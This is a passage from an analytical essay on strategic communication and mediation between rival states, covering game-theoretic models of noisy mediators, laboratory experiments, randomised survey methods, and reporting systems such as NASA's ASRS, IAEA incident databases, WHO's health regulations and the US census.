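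A mediator could pass on every report of a grave hazard and relay a quarter of minor reports as grave. The receiver then responds to a "grave" message with 0.8. Responses of 0 and 0.8 are equally far from what a sender with a grave hazard wants, so that sender has no reason to lie. The receiver's loss falls to 0.10, but the sender's rises to 0.14. A mediator on the receiver's side would gladly use this rule, while one on the sender's side would pass on nothing.

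Salamanca proves that a mediator on the sender's side will always keep silent if the receiver's two preferred responses are at least twice as far apart as the sender's. If they are closer than that, mediators on either side choose the same rule. In both situations, mediation fails if the case that tempts the sender to lie is too likely.

A sender may also refuse to take part. In this example it would refuse, because it does worse with the mediator whether the hazard is minor or grave. With a milder conflict it might gain in one case and lose in the other, but it cannot take part only when it would gain, because the receiver would draw conclusions from a refusal. Salamanca finds that such a sender will accept even a mediator that favours the other side.

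### A mediator with interests of its own

A mediator that cannot commit to a rule may still act as if it had committed to one, if its own interests give it reason to. *Communication via a strategic mediator* (Ivanov, 2010) proves that, for any bias between sender and receiver, some self-interested mediator serves the receiver as well as the best neutral one.

In the example with a sender bias of 1/4, the two recommendations are 1/4 and 7/12. Suppose the mediator wants a response 1/6 lower than the receiver does. After a graver report, the average severity is 7/12, so the mediator wants a response of 5/12. This is halfway between the two recommendations, so the mediator is willing to choose between them at random. After a minor report, it always prefers the lower one. If it picks the lower recommendation for one in ten of the graver reports, nobody can gain by changing strategy, and the receiver's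 loss is 0.0625, the same as with the neutral mediator.

The sender wants a stronger response than the receiver does, while this mediator wants a weaker one and so has its own reason to tone down some alarms. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a similar effect in a ministry, where a senior official whose bias is opposite to a junior official's garbles the junior's reports in his own interest, and the minister benefits.

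The mediator's bias need not be exactly right. If it wants a response 0.2 lower than the receiver does, there is an equilibrium in which it tones down about 3 percent of the alarms and the receiver's loss is 0.0658. If the difference is 0.1, it tones down nearly two-thirds of them and the loss is 0.0758. Both losses are smaller than the 0.0833 from direct talk. But the two states must know roughly what the mediator wants, and the mediator has no incentive to tone down alarms at the required frequency, since it is indifferent between its recommendations.

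That random choice is essential. In *Hierarchical cheap talk*, Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) study messages that pass through a chain of self-interested go-betweens, as a warning might pass from an agency through a foreign ministry and an embassy. They prove that if nobody in the chain randomises, the chain can never convey more than direct talk, and the order of the go-betweens makes no difference. Both results can fail when someone randomises.

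A mediator biased in the same direction as the sender is less promising. *A strategic mediator who is biased into the same direction* shows, in a version of the model with separate levels of severity, that such a mediator can also improve communication, but only if direct talk already conveys something. The mediator therefore doesn't help when direct talk between two states conveys nothing, which is when they most need mediation.

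### Doing without a trusted person

In the hazard-and-failure game, two states could replace the mediator with three playing cards, one red and two black. After both sides inspect the cards, the sender privately seals each one in an identical envelope. It offers the receiver two of the envelopes and burns the third. If there is a shared hazard, the offered envelopes contain the red card and a black card, and if there is a failure, they contain the two black cards. The receiver opens one at random, and the two states burn the other unopened.

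The receiver sees red in half the cases of a shared hazard and never after a failure, the same result as under the mediator's rule. The sender cannot improve the odds because there is only one red card. The scheme still depends on the sender not secretly adding another red card and on the receiver not opening the second envelope. They also have to refuse any request to play again.

The jointly controlled lotteries described earlier are simpler, but they cannot supply this kind of noise on their own. Both sides see the result, so the receiver would know whether the lottery had altered a message.

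A mediator can draw a pair of recommended moves and tell each player only its own. In 2000 the cryptographers Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin showed how two players can use encryption to do this without the mediator. One player encrypts and shuffles a list of possible pairs. The other picks a pair without reading it, and each player then learns only its own move. Mathematical proofs let each player check that the other followed the procedure, and a player caught cheating faces retaliation.

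Their players have no private information to report, but general methods for computing on encrypted inputs extend the idea to a sender who does. Each state must then trust that the other cannot break the encryption, which is hard for governments that employ professional codebreakers.

A machine can also do part of the mediator's job without making random choices. *Mediated Talk* (Lehrer, 1996) shows that, for a broad class of games, a fixed mechanism can replace a mediator that draws lots. The mechanism takes private inputs from the players and announces public outputs, so somebody still has to keep the inputs secret.

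In 2003 Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that three or more players who can talk in private and make public announcements can achieve without a mediator almost anything they could achieve with one. The result requires that every player, whatever its secret, does better under the mediated outcome than in some equilibrium without communication. The players can then punish a cheat by returning to that equilibrium. The hazard-and-failure game does not meet this condition even if a third party joins, because a sender with a failure gets 130 both with the mediator and without communication.

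Ittai Abraham, Joseph Halpern and co-authors asked in 2006 how many parties it takes to replace a mediator when some of them may collude. One technique is to split the report among the parties. The sender writes the report as a number, picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that height, and gives each party a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two parties could combine their points to find the line and recover the number, but one point alone reveals nothing about it. The parties can then apply the mediator's rule to their points without any of them seeing the report.

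Replacing the mediator with messages among the parties, without relying on punishment, takes more than three times as many parties as might collude, counting the sender and receiver. Four parties are enough to guard against any one of them, and seven against any two. These numbers assume that messages arrive on a known schedule. If delays are unpredictable, more than four times as many parties as might collude are enough, according to *Implementing Mediators with Cheap Talk*, a Cornell University thesis, so five parties can guard against any one and nine against any two.

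The mathematics treats the parties as interchangeable, but rival states have allies. In a group of seven, a rival and two cooperative allies form a coalition of three. Guarding against a coalition of that size takes at least ten parties, even when messages arrive on time.

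## Evidence from laboratory experiments and international crises

The arguments so far assume that both sides work out what each message implies and act on it. Economists have tested whether people do this by paying students to play the senders, receivers and rivals in the models, usually with a computer as the mediator. The students told the truth more often when they reported to a mediator. But they also misread messages and rejected proposals that, under the theory, they should have accepted, and most of the predicted benefit disappeared.

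### Mediated talk in the hazard-and-failure game

Blume, Lai and Lim ran their experiment at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology with 456 students, who saw only abstract situations and payoffs. In a 2019 draft, they describe five versions of the game. In two, the sender's message went straight to the receiver. In the other three, a computer changed half of the hazard reports into failure reports, under a rule that everyone knew. The versions also differed in wording, with some messages naming the situation and others a response. Each student kept the same role for 60 rounds, with a randomly chosen partner in each.

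| | Direct talk, first 10 rounds | Direct talk, last 10 rounds | Mediated talk, first 10 rounds | Mediated talk, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders with a failure who admit it | 39% | 12% | 79% | 75% |
| Receivers who choose the joint response after a hazard message | 48% | 13% | 83% | 68% |
| Sender's average payoff | 80.5 | 80.9 | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Receiver's average payoff | 84.7 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 |

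Senders who communicated directly were fairly candid at first, but by the end nearly all of them reported a hazard regardless of what they knew. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, note that people in such experiments persistently share more than theory predicts. They find that most of this honesty is the best response to what the sender believes about the other player. A sender who is honest for that reason will stop once honesty no longer serves their interests, as senders did here. With the mediator, three-quarters of senders were still admitting failures at the end.

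The receivers did worse. In the last ten rounds of mediated talk, 23 percent of those who got a failure message exploited the supposed failure. That is a mistake whatever the sender's strategy, because under this rule a failure message is never reliable enough to make exploitation worthwhile. Without a mediator, it would be the right response to an honest sender. Blume and colleagues suggest that about a fifth of the players analysed the game as if the computer were not there, and 60 rounds of practice did not correct this. In their 2024 overview, Blume and colleagues mention a similar mistake in an experiment by Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego. More information got through when senders could commit to a rule for their messages, but some senders behaved as if they could not commit.

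These mistakes lowered both sides' payoffs. Compared with direct talk, mediation raised the receivers' average payoff by 4.8 points, close to the predicted 5, but the senders' by only 4.9 points, well below the predicted 12.5. If the receivers had ignored every message and taken general precautions, both sides would have averaged about 95, more than the students averaged with either mediation or direct talk. Receivers in direct talk averaged less than 90, the lowest payoff possible with general precautions.

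Most of the shortfall under mediation came from needless exploitation. Receivers chose to exploit in 16 percent of the last ten rounds, and in nearly half of those cases the hazard was real. Based on the reported frequencies, senders would have averaged about 100 and receivers about 95 if receivers had taken general precautions instead. A foreign ministry would presumably study the rule more carefully than a student earning about US$15 for the session. But the sender suffers most of the harm if the ministry gets it wrong, and a government that expects such errors has less reason to confess.

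Groups playing by the same rules also behaved very differently. In one session with a mediator, only 29 percent of senders followed the honest strategy in at least 70 percent of their choices, while in several others every sender did.

In the 2019 draft, the wording of the messages did not affect how play ended up. In the published version of 2023, Blume and colleagues qualify this, reporting that mediation improves information sharing only when the language fits the mediation rule. When the language did not fit, mediation failed, even though a series of standard theoretical criteria all predicted a different outcome.

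Their explanation is that people start from the plain meaning of the words and reason from there. A mediator would go against that meaning if, for example, it passed on every "hazard" message and altered half of the "failure" messages. In theory, this rule works as well as the original if senders call their hazards failures and their failures hazards. Real senders would be unlikely to adopt this code, and if they used the words in their ordinary sense, the noise would protect the wrong message.

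### More honesty but no more peace

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila tested the model of the disputed prize on 144 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. The stakes were the same as in the earlier example. Each player had a one in two chance of being strong in half of the sessions and a one in three chance in the other half.

Every student played 20 rounds with direct messages and 20 with a computer that applied the best possible mediation rule, which stayed on a screen in front of them throughout. They also played 30 rounds in which the students took turns as the mediator. Casella and colleagues report these results:

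| | Direct talk | Student mediator | Computer mediator | Best case for the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Half of players strong** | | | | |
| Weak players who admit weakness | 31% | 38% | 57% | 100% |
| Peaceful outcomes | 57% | 50% | 55% | 87.5% |
| **One-third of players strong** | | | | |
| Weak players who admit weakness | 30% | 49% | 64% | 100% |
| Peaceful outcomes | 49% | 40% | 46% | 78% |

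Weak players were about twice as likely to admit their weakness to the computer as to their opponent. Yet peace was no more frequent with the computer than with direct talk; the small differences were not statistically significant.

The students had no public lottery of the kind that makes a peace conference effective in theory. Simple equilibria without one predict peace in 59 percent of cases when half the players are strong and 44 percent when a third are, close to the rates observed with direct talk. The mediator fell far short of its predicted performance.

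### Why hidden strength stopped working

When half the players are strong, the best rule keeps the peace by sometimes proposing an equal split so that a player can't tell that the opponent is weak. Strong players who had honestly reported their strength rejected more than a third of these offers.

The rule leaves no margin for error. If everyone is honest, a strong player who is offered 50 can also expect exactly 50 from fighting. But if one weak player in ten claims to be strong, a strong player who is offered an equal split is slightly more likely to be facing a weak opponent. This is because the computer proposes an equal split against a strong player half the time when a weak player lies, but only three times in eight when the weak player tells the truth. The expected value of fighting then rises to 50.3, so the strong player should reject the offer.

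This reasoning is self-reinforcing. If strong players expect each other to reject equal splits, a strong opponent will fight whatever they do, so accepting matters only against a weak opponent, from whom they could take 70 by force. Every strong player should therefore reject equal splits, and this is an equilibrium even if nobody lies. Peace then occurs only between two weak players and in the mixed pairs that get a 70–30 proposal, so its probability falls from 87.5 percent to 56 percent.

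Casella and colleagues prove that, in this model, whenever the best rule hides strength, the slightest expected dishonesty makes rejection the best choice for every strong player, and the chance of peace drops abruptly. Their proof assumes that players care only about their average payoff. A player who dislikes risk might still accept, but the students' choices in other parts of the experiment gave little sign that risk aversion was why so many accepted.

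The students were more peaceable than the theory predicts when some players lie, since strong players accepted nearly 60 percent of equal splits. Only five of the 72 students in these sessions always told the truth and always accepted an equal split, as the best equilibrium requires. Four others always told the truth but always rejected an equal split. Most of the rest varied their behaviour from round to round.

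Failing to choose the best response to the others' behaviour cost most students little. In the strong role, 93 percent lost less than 5 percent of their possible earnings this way, and in the weak role 64 percent did. Random play would have cost them more, so they were not simply confused. But a choice that made little difference to a player's own earnings could still turn a settlement into a war.

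Hidden strength cannot explain the failure when only a third of players are strong, because the best rule then conceals nothing. In this case, many strong players told the computer that they were weak and then rejected its proposal. This did not lower their payoffs, because a strong player gets 70 from a weak opponent either by reporting honestly and agreeing or by lying and fighting. Fighting, however, leaves the weak opponent with nothing instead of 30. Casella and colleagues suggest that some players may have wanted to decide for themselves whether to fight.

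### A less ambitious rule

If the best rule is too fragile, a mediator could choose one with a margin for error. Casella and colleagues give the best rule under which the mediator hides nothing when half the players are strong. The mediator makes the same proposals as in the peace conference described earlier, so the chance of peace is 80 percent if every player is honest.

Under this rule, a strong player who is offered 50 knows that the opponent also claimed to be strong. If all strong players report honestly and accept equal splits, a strong player gains by refusing only when more than three-quarters of weak players falsely claim to be strong. In the experiment, about 38 percent of weak players' reports to the computer counted as claims of strength. If the students had lied at that rate and accepted every proposal, the chance of peace would have been about 62 percent, compared with the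 55 percent they achieved. The main benefit, however, would be that a few lies no longer give strong players a reason to fight. Casella and colleagues recommend testing rules with more slack, which their experiment did not do.

Meirowitz and colleagues, using the same model of conflict as Casella and colleagues, concluded in 2019 that mediation with hidden strength was the only institution for settling disputes that would not encourage states to arm. Casella and colleagues urge caution about this conclusion in light of their results, because this version of mediation depends on near-perfect honesty.

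### When students were the mediators

The student mediators had no announced rule and no reputation to protect. They earned 60 points if both players accepted their proposal, 20 if either rejected it and 40 if they refused to mediate, so they had some reason to refuse when they expected a rejection.

The student mediators followed roughly the same pattern as the computer, but they were too lenient when both players claimed to be strong. When half the players were strong, the students quit in 36 percent of these cases, compared with 50 percent under the best rule. When a third were strong, the computer always quit in these cases, and the students were even more lenient. Weak players were less honest with the students than with the computer. After adjusting for the order of play and other differences, peace was about 8 percentage points less frequent with student mediators than when the players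 talked directly.

This fits Kydd's doubt that a mediator who wants peace would let a conflict happen to keep the parties honest. It is weak evidence about professional mediators, though, because the students were untrained and the groups changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation for carrying out a threat to quit.

### Noise in surveys about sensitive subjects

Researchers have tested noise most thoroughly with people who are asked to report a harasser or admit to a crime. These people face a problem like that of a state with an embarrassing secret, because their audience may use an honest answer against them.

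In randomised response, the respondents add the noise themselves, for example by rolling a die in private. Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), in *Eliciting private information with noise*, paid subjects a small reward for truthful answers, too little to make honesty worthwhile under direct questioning but enough when the die made their answers less revealing. Randomised response made people more truthful, even when the truth made them look worse. But the game has many equilibria, and behaviour was closer to those in which only some people tell the truth. That undermines the method's main use, estimating how common a trait is, because the formula assumes that everybody is honest.

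Another drawback is that the die sometimes requires an innocent respondent to give an answer that sounds like an admission, which a nervous person may refuse to do. A state that has had no accident might likewise object to a procedure that could make it appear to report one.

Chassang and Zehnder (2019), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, compared randomised response with hard garbling, in which the survey itself distorts some of the answers. In theory, only hard garbling should help when potential informants in an organisation fear retaliation, because they can ignore the die used in randomised response.

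In the laboratory, hard garbling produced more informative reports than direct questioning. Randomised response did much better than predicted. Some subjects made false accusations, which slightly but persistently biased the estimated effect of the survey design. When subjects could learn from the results of many other groups, their behaviour moved closer to the theoretical prediction. Chassang and Zehnder conclude that organisations cannot rely on randomised response, but that hard garbling should keep working as people gain experience. The published version, *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (2024), confirms the advantage of hard garbling over direct questioning.

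The largest effects come from a field experiment with a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Researchers interviewed 2,245 workers by phone about their supervisors' behaviour, according to the development economics website VoxDev. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint did not prove that the worker had made one. González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues report in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* that this raised reporting of physical harassment by 290 percent, sexual harassment by 271 percent and threatening behaviour by 45 percent. The reporting rates under direct questioning were 1.5, 1.8 and 9.9 percent, so these increases imply rates of about 5.9, 6.7 and 14.4 percent with the noise added.

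In the same experiment, interviewers built rapport with some workers, and the survey left out which team others belonged to. Neither method increased reporting. Leaving out the team is a form of filtering, so random noise increased reporting in this factory, but withholding an identifying detail did not.

These results may not carry over to governments. Rival states are too few for the noise to average out, and they may have less in common with each other than workers have with the managers who commissioned the survey. Nobody yet knows how much noise is best in practice. The AEA RCT Registry's *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* describes a follow-up that compares higher and lower rates of noise across several Bangladeshi factories.

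### Mediation in real crises

Mediation between states is common. Kyle Beardsley wrote in 2011 that half of all interstate wars since the First World War, and a third of all international crises, had involved mediation. Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues put the share at almost two-thirds of the crises between 1990 and 1996. Casella and colleagues quote both sources. These figures measure how often governments accept a third party, not whether this makes peace more likely.

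Comparing crises with and without a mediator does not show whether mediators help, because mediators do not enter crises at random. Suppose half of all crises are easy and half are hard, and that without a mediator 80 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones end peacefully. Suppose also that a mediator raises either rate by 10 percentage points, but takes part in only a tenth of the easy crises and in half of the hard ones. Mediators would then appear to do harm even though they help in both kinds of crisis, because 48 percent of mediated crises would end peacefully, compared with 62 percent of the rest.

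The bias can also make mediation look more effective than it is. Mediators may avoid hopeless cases to protect their reputations, and governments that already want a settlement may be more willing to accept a mediator. If mediators took part in half of the easy crises and a tenth of the hard ones, and had no effect, 72 percent of mediated crises would end peacefully, compared with 48 percent of the others. A statistician can adjust for recorded differences such as the balance of forces or the number of casualties. How badly each government wants to avoid a war is much harder to record, and it probably affects both whether a mediator takes part and how the crisis ends.

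Comparing kinds of mediator raises a similar problem. Kydd's theory implies that a mediator with its own intelligence and some sympathy for the state it is warning should do better than one that cares only about peace. But a state's allies usually know more about it than outsiders do, and can often offer it aid or threaten to withhold support. If sympathetic mediators succeed more often, the reason could be their sympathies, their knowledge or their leverage.

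Wilkenfeld and colleagues also ran experiments in which participants re-enacted past crises with mediators trained to follow different procedures. Assigning the procedures removes much of the selection problem found in the historical record, and the scenarios are more realistic than laboratory games about dividing 100 points. But as Casella and colleagues point out, such experiments are less closely tied to the theory, so they do not test a particular mediation rule.

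Neither the historical statistics nor the re-enactments isolate the effect of noise or confidentiality. A real mediator may carry secrets between the parties, propose terms, offer money and apply pressure in the same week. Historical records may show that a mediator took part and how the crisis ended, but they rarely show everything each side said in private, and even more rarely whether the mediator altered any of it by a known rule.

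Even with perfect records, the effect would be hard to detect. A researcher would need about 375 crises with confidential mediation and 375 comparable ones with open talks to detect a difference of 7.5 percentage points, the gap between the mediator and the conference in the prize example. This assumes the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive and a 20 percent risk of missing a real effect.

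## How existing bodies handle sensitive reports

Records of past crises rarely show what a mediator did with the secrets it heard. Permanent reporting bodies are easier to study because they publish their rules. Flight crews, nuclear regulators and health ministries have sent these bodies embarrassing reports for decades.

### Why pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and descended too early. The aircraft hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning other pilots.

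The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System but chose not to run it. It expected that crews would not trust a programme run by the agency that enforces the rules, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. So NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has operated the system since April 1976.

Reporters give their names on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back as proof of filing. An analyst then removes anything else in the report that could identify the reporter. NASA publishes many of the anonymised reports and alerts organisations that could fix the problems they describe.

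The reporter gets two kinds of protection. A federal regulation bars the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who filed a report within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot has had no other in the past five years.

This immunity encourages honest reports, as noise does in the theory, but works better. Suppose the receiver in the hazard-and-failure game could bind itself never to exploit a failure. A sender with a failure would then admit it, because it would get 130 from general precautions but only 80 from falsely claiming a shared hazard. A sender that knew of a real hazard would also report it. The sender would average 120 and the receiver 105, compared with 107.5 and 100 under the mediator that alters half the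 hazard reports. Pilots can rely on the FAA's promise because a court would enforce it, but no court could stop a rival government from exploiting what it had learned.

NASA generally receives more than 10,000 aviation safety reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all. In February 2026 it received 8,846, including 4,695 from airline and air-taxi pilots and only 266 from air traffic controllers. It issued 36 alerts that month. These figures show that people use the system, but they don't measure how often things go wrong in the air, partly because a pilot who fears a suspension has more reason to file than one who doesn't. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* also warns that the agency does not verify the reports.

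Removing names also conceals a pilot's identity better than it would a state's, because thousands of crews could have strayed from their assigned altitude on a given day, but only a handful of governments could have lost plutonium from a weapons plant.

### What states must report about nuclear accidents

After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government announced the accident only after a power plant in Sweden had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites.

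Under the Convention, a state must immediately notify the IAEA and every state that the accident may physically affect. It must then supply what it knows about the cause, the radioactive release, the weather that will carry it and its own protective measures. This duty covers only accidents in which radiation has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety. Reporting other nuclear accidents is voluntary. In practice, the state that had the accident is the first to judge whether it must report it.

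The IAEA must pass each notification on at once and provide the details to any member or party that asks, although a state can give details in confidence. It acts mostly as a relay, and in the Crawford–Sobel model a relay adds nothing to direct talk. The duty to notify probably owes more of its force to the risk of detection. Detectors abroad will pick up a large release, so a government that hides one can expect to be found out, but it has no such reason to report a small one.

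### Confidential nuclear databases

Most nuclear incidents send no radiation across a border. For thefts, losses and smuggling, the IAEA has run the Incident and Trafficking Database since 1995. A state that joins takes on no duty to report, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023). If it does report, it fills in a form with two parts:

- Part 1 gives the date, the place, the type of incident, the material and whether anyone has recovered it.
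- Part 2 describes what happened.

All participating states receive both parts of a report unless the reporting state restricts Part 2. International organisations receive only Part 1, and the public gets aggregate statistics. The IAEA also asks states to leave out the names of the people involved.

When a state restricts Part 2, the IAEA leaves that part out of its own analysis as well, until the state lifts the restriction. The mediators in the theory, by contrast, still act on the reports they hide.

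States can also be vague without restricting anything. According to its *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*, the IAEA sorts incidents into three groups: those with a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use, those without one, and those reported in too little detail to classify. A government that does not want to say whether smugglers were behind a theft can keep the incident in the third group by leaving out details.

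In 2025, 34 of the 145 participating states reported 236 incidents, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). The IAEA attributes the increase from 147 in 2024 to late reports of older incidents. The totals don't show whether the other 111 states had nothing to report in 2025 or withheld reports. The guidelines encourage states to report within 24 hours but note that they rarely do.

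States have a reason to join the database because members can see other states' reports. But members get this access whether or not they file any reports of their own, so the IAEA cannot reward honesty with information as Dai and Merotto's mediator does, and members have very little reason to be candid.

A separate system covers incidents at nuclear power plants. Its founding guidelines, in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant*, limit who can read reports rather than hiding their source. A detailed report names the plant, the unit and the company that runs it, but reports circulate for official use only. A state can also ask for a report to go only to a fixed list of recipients, who need the state's permission to pass it on. A country without reactors may read the reports provided it agrees to start reporting if it ever builds one.

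The system had 37 participating countries in 2022, according to the IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*. Members filed 246 reports from 2015 to 2017, according to the IAEA/NEA, and about 240 in the previous three years. With some 440 power reactors in the world, that is roughly one report a year for every five reactors. The steady flow suggests that regulators find the exchange useful, but most of them also share an interest in avoiding the next accident, so their bias is probably small.

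The IAEA (2026) hosts a public list of nuclear events, and national authorities write the entries. On 1 April 2026 Iran's regulator used it to report that American and Israeli strikes had hit a steel factory containing radioactive sources. A state may be much quicker to publish damage caused by an enemy than to publish its own mistakes.

### When WHO can go around a silent government

A government facing a disease outbreak has reason to play it down, because other states may turn away its travellers and goods. The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, address this mainly by giving the World Health Organization (WHO) information from sources other than the government.

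A state must first assess whether the event has a serious impact, whether it is unusual, whether it is likely to spread abroad, and whether it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these apply, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment, so a slow assessment postpones the deadline.

The text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) then sets out what happens if WHO hears of an outbreak from someone else, such as a doctor, a newspaper or another government:

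1. Under Article 9, WHO may take the report into account, but it must consult the state concerned and try to get verification before acting on it. It may keep the source confidential only where it can justify doing so.
2. Under Article 10, the state has 24 hours to reply and to provide the information it has. WHO must also offer to help it assess the danger.
3. If the state declines the offer and the risk is serious enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states, taking the state's views into account.

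The amendments changed the wording of the last step from "may" to "should", which gives WHO less excuse for staying silent but does not create a binding duty. They took effect on 19 September 2025 and by spring 2026 applied to 182 of the 196 parties, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*.

Article 11 gives more protection to a state's own notification. Unless the state agrees otherwise, WHO may not make it generally available to other governments until one of several conditions is met. WHO may share the information once it has declared an international emergency or confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries. It may also do so if control measures are likely to fail, if the state lacks the capacity to carry them out, or if immediate international controls are needed. WHO must consult the state before sharing the information, but does not need its consent.

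This restriction covers only what a state reports itself, not what WHO learns from unofficial sources. A government that expects the news to come out anyway therefore has a reason to report first, because doing so gives it some control over the timing. WHO has estimated that more than 60 percent of first outbreak reports come from unofficial sources, so this expectation is reasonable for many outbreaks. The same figure means that the duty to notify often fails to produce the first warning.

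### Intelligence about other states

In the nuclear and health systems, governments report mainly on themselves. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, studied what they report about each other. A state that discovers a rival's secret nuclear site may want the world to act, but the evidence can reveal how it found out. For example, a satellite photograph shows how sharp the state's cameras are, and a transcript shows whose phone it has tapped. An international body can ease this dilemma if it can receive the evidence in secret, then analyse it and act on it without sharing it.

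Carnegie and Carson compiled new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA and analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. According to their article's summary, states shared more intelligence once the IAEA had become better at protecting it, and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. In a well-known example of such sharing, American officials showed the IAEA's board satellite photographs of suspected waste sites in North Korea at a closed meeting in February 1993, and the agency pressed for an inspection.

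The finding on sharing is unsurprising if secrecy matters to intelligence agencies. The finding on facilities needs more caution. The IAEA became much more willing to use intelligence after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden. The Cold War had just ended, and the agency was also seeking wider powers of inspection. Either change could have reduced the number of secret sites.

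The arrangement also differs from the mediation described in the theory, because the IAEA can often send inspectors to check a tip. Its record of handling intelligence is therefore better evidence for secrecy combined with checking than for secrecy alone.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Carnegie and Carson argue that it gives well-informed states subtle influence, since they choose which tips to pass on, and that it conflicts with the ideal of open international institutions. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for intelligence agencies and inspectors, but considers it critical for verifying arms control agreements.

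Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing violations can weaken a rule by showing how many states break it and by making each violation look more threatening to other states. An inspector may therefore have reason to keep quiet about a violation even when no source needs protection.

### The US census and its published noise

The US Census Bureau alters its figures at random, using a published rule. It must publish population counts for areas as small as a city block, but the law forbids it to reveal anyone's answers. In earlier censuses it swapped the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere and kept the swapping rate secret. Its researchers later tried to reconstruct individual records from the tables published for 2010. They reported that matching the results with commercial data correctly identified about 52 million people, or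 17 percent of the population.

For the 2020 census the Bureau adopted differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's answers can affect what it publishes. The limit depends on a number, ε. Changing one person's record can multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^ε, apart from a negligible exception. For Warner's die, which makes a "yes" twice as likely from a person with the trait as from a person without it, ε is about 0.7.

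The US Census Bureau added a random amount, positive or negative, to most of its counts. It then adjusted the results so that no count was negative and the tables added up. It published the program it used and the amount of noise. But it left the total population of each state exact, because those totals determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives.

The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the Bureau had not shown a real threat. They argued that it had not compared its reconstruction with guesswork, and that most of the matches it reported between reconstructed and real records would have occurred by chance. Kosuke Imai and other political scientists and statisticians found that the new method systematically undercounted racially and politically mixed precincts. They traced the problem to the adjustments the Bureau made after adding the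 noise. Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using the method, but a federal court dismissed the case in June 2021.

The Bureau replied that swapping had distorted the older figures too, and that users could not account for those errors because their size was secret. It also made the tables more accurate by reducing the noise, raising the total ε from 12.2 in test data that April to 19.61 in the final redistricting tables. But e^19.61 is over 300 million, so the formal guarantee is very weak. Any practical protection comes from how the Bureau spread the noise over the tables, and critics can fairly ask how much protection remains.

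The census shows that a public body can announce a random rule, apply it and withstand the complaints. It does not show that noise makes people more honest, because the law requires an answer and about two-thirds of households responded without a visit in both 2010 and 2020. The census also had the advantage of large counts, since an error of five people hardly matters in a town of 5,000. The same error would matter far more for the states that reported to the trafficking database in 2025, which averaged seven incidents each.

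### Bodies that filter but do not randomise

None of the published rules of the safety and security bodies provides for random alteration.

| System | Who reports | What it holds back | Random alteration | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | crews and other aviation staff | names and identifying details | none | 8,846 reports in February 2026 |
| Trafficking database | governments | details the reporting state restricts | none | 236 incidents in 2025, from 34 of 145 states |
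| Reactor incident system | governments | reports, from anyone outside the approved readership | none | 246 reports in 2015–2017 |
| Health Regulations | governments and unofficial sources | notifications, until a listed condition holds | none | most first reports are unofficial |
| Intelligence given to the IAEA | governments, about others | sources and methods | none known | rose as protection improved |
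| US census | households | exact local counts | yes, by a published rule | about two-thirds respond without a visit |

An official could alter reports in secret without this appearing in the rules, but that would not encourage honesty, because the receiver would not know to take it into account. Late filings in the trafficking database blur the yearly totals much as noise would, but governments cannot adjust for them because nobody knows how many are still to come.

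These bodies have good reasons to avoid noise. The IAEA set up its database to provide authoritative information, and the Health Regulations require states to send accurate details of an outbreak. A false report of stolen uranium or a new influenza strain could lead states to close their borders before anyone could correct it.

In the Crawford–Sobel model, filtering one sender's reports achieves nothing that direct talk could not. Yet bodies that filter reports without adding noise have received millions of them, probably because these bodies also change the sender's situation in ways the model leaves out. The FAA gives up the right to punish, WHO has other ways of finding out, and the IAEA can hide a source from everyone who doesn't need to know it. NASA's success is therefore poor evidence that a confidential body could get honest reports from rival states without offering immunity or having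 independent information. None of these bodies has tried adding noise, so its absence is not evidence against the theory.

The IAEA could try adding deliberate noise to warnings from its trafficking database with fairly little burden on members. Suppose a state reports, in a restricted Part 2, that thieves defeated a type of lock that many countries use. The IAEA could advise all members to inspect such locks without mentioning the theft, but members would guess that one had just occurred. If the IAEA announced that it would also send similar advice at random, about as often as real incidents prompted it, each notice would have only about an even chance of reflecting a recent theft. The random notices would be false alarms, the kind of error called for in the theory when a sender is inclined to conceal, and each would lead at most to an unnecessary inspection by members.

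## Whether an AI incident body could act as a mediator

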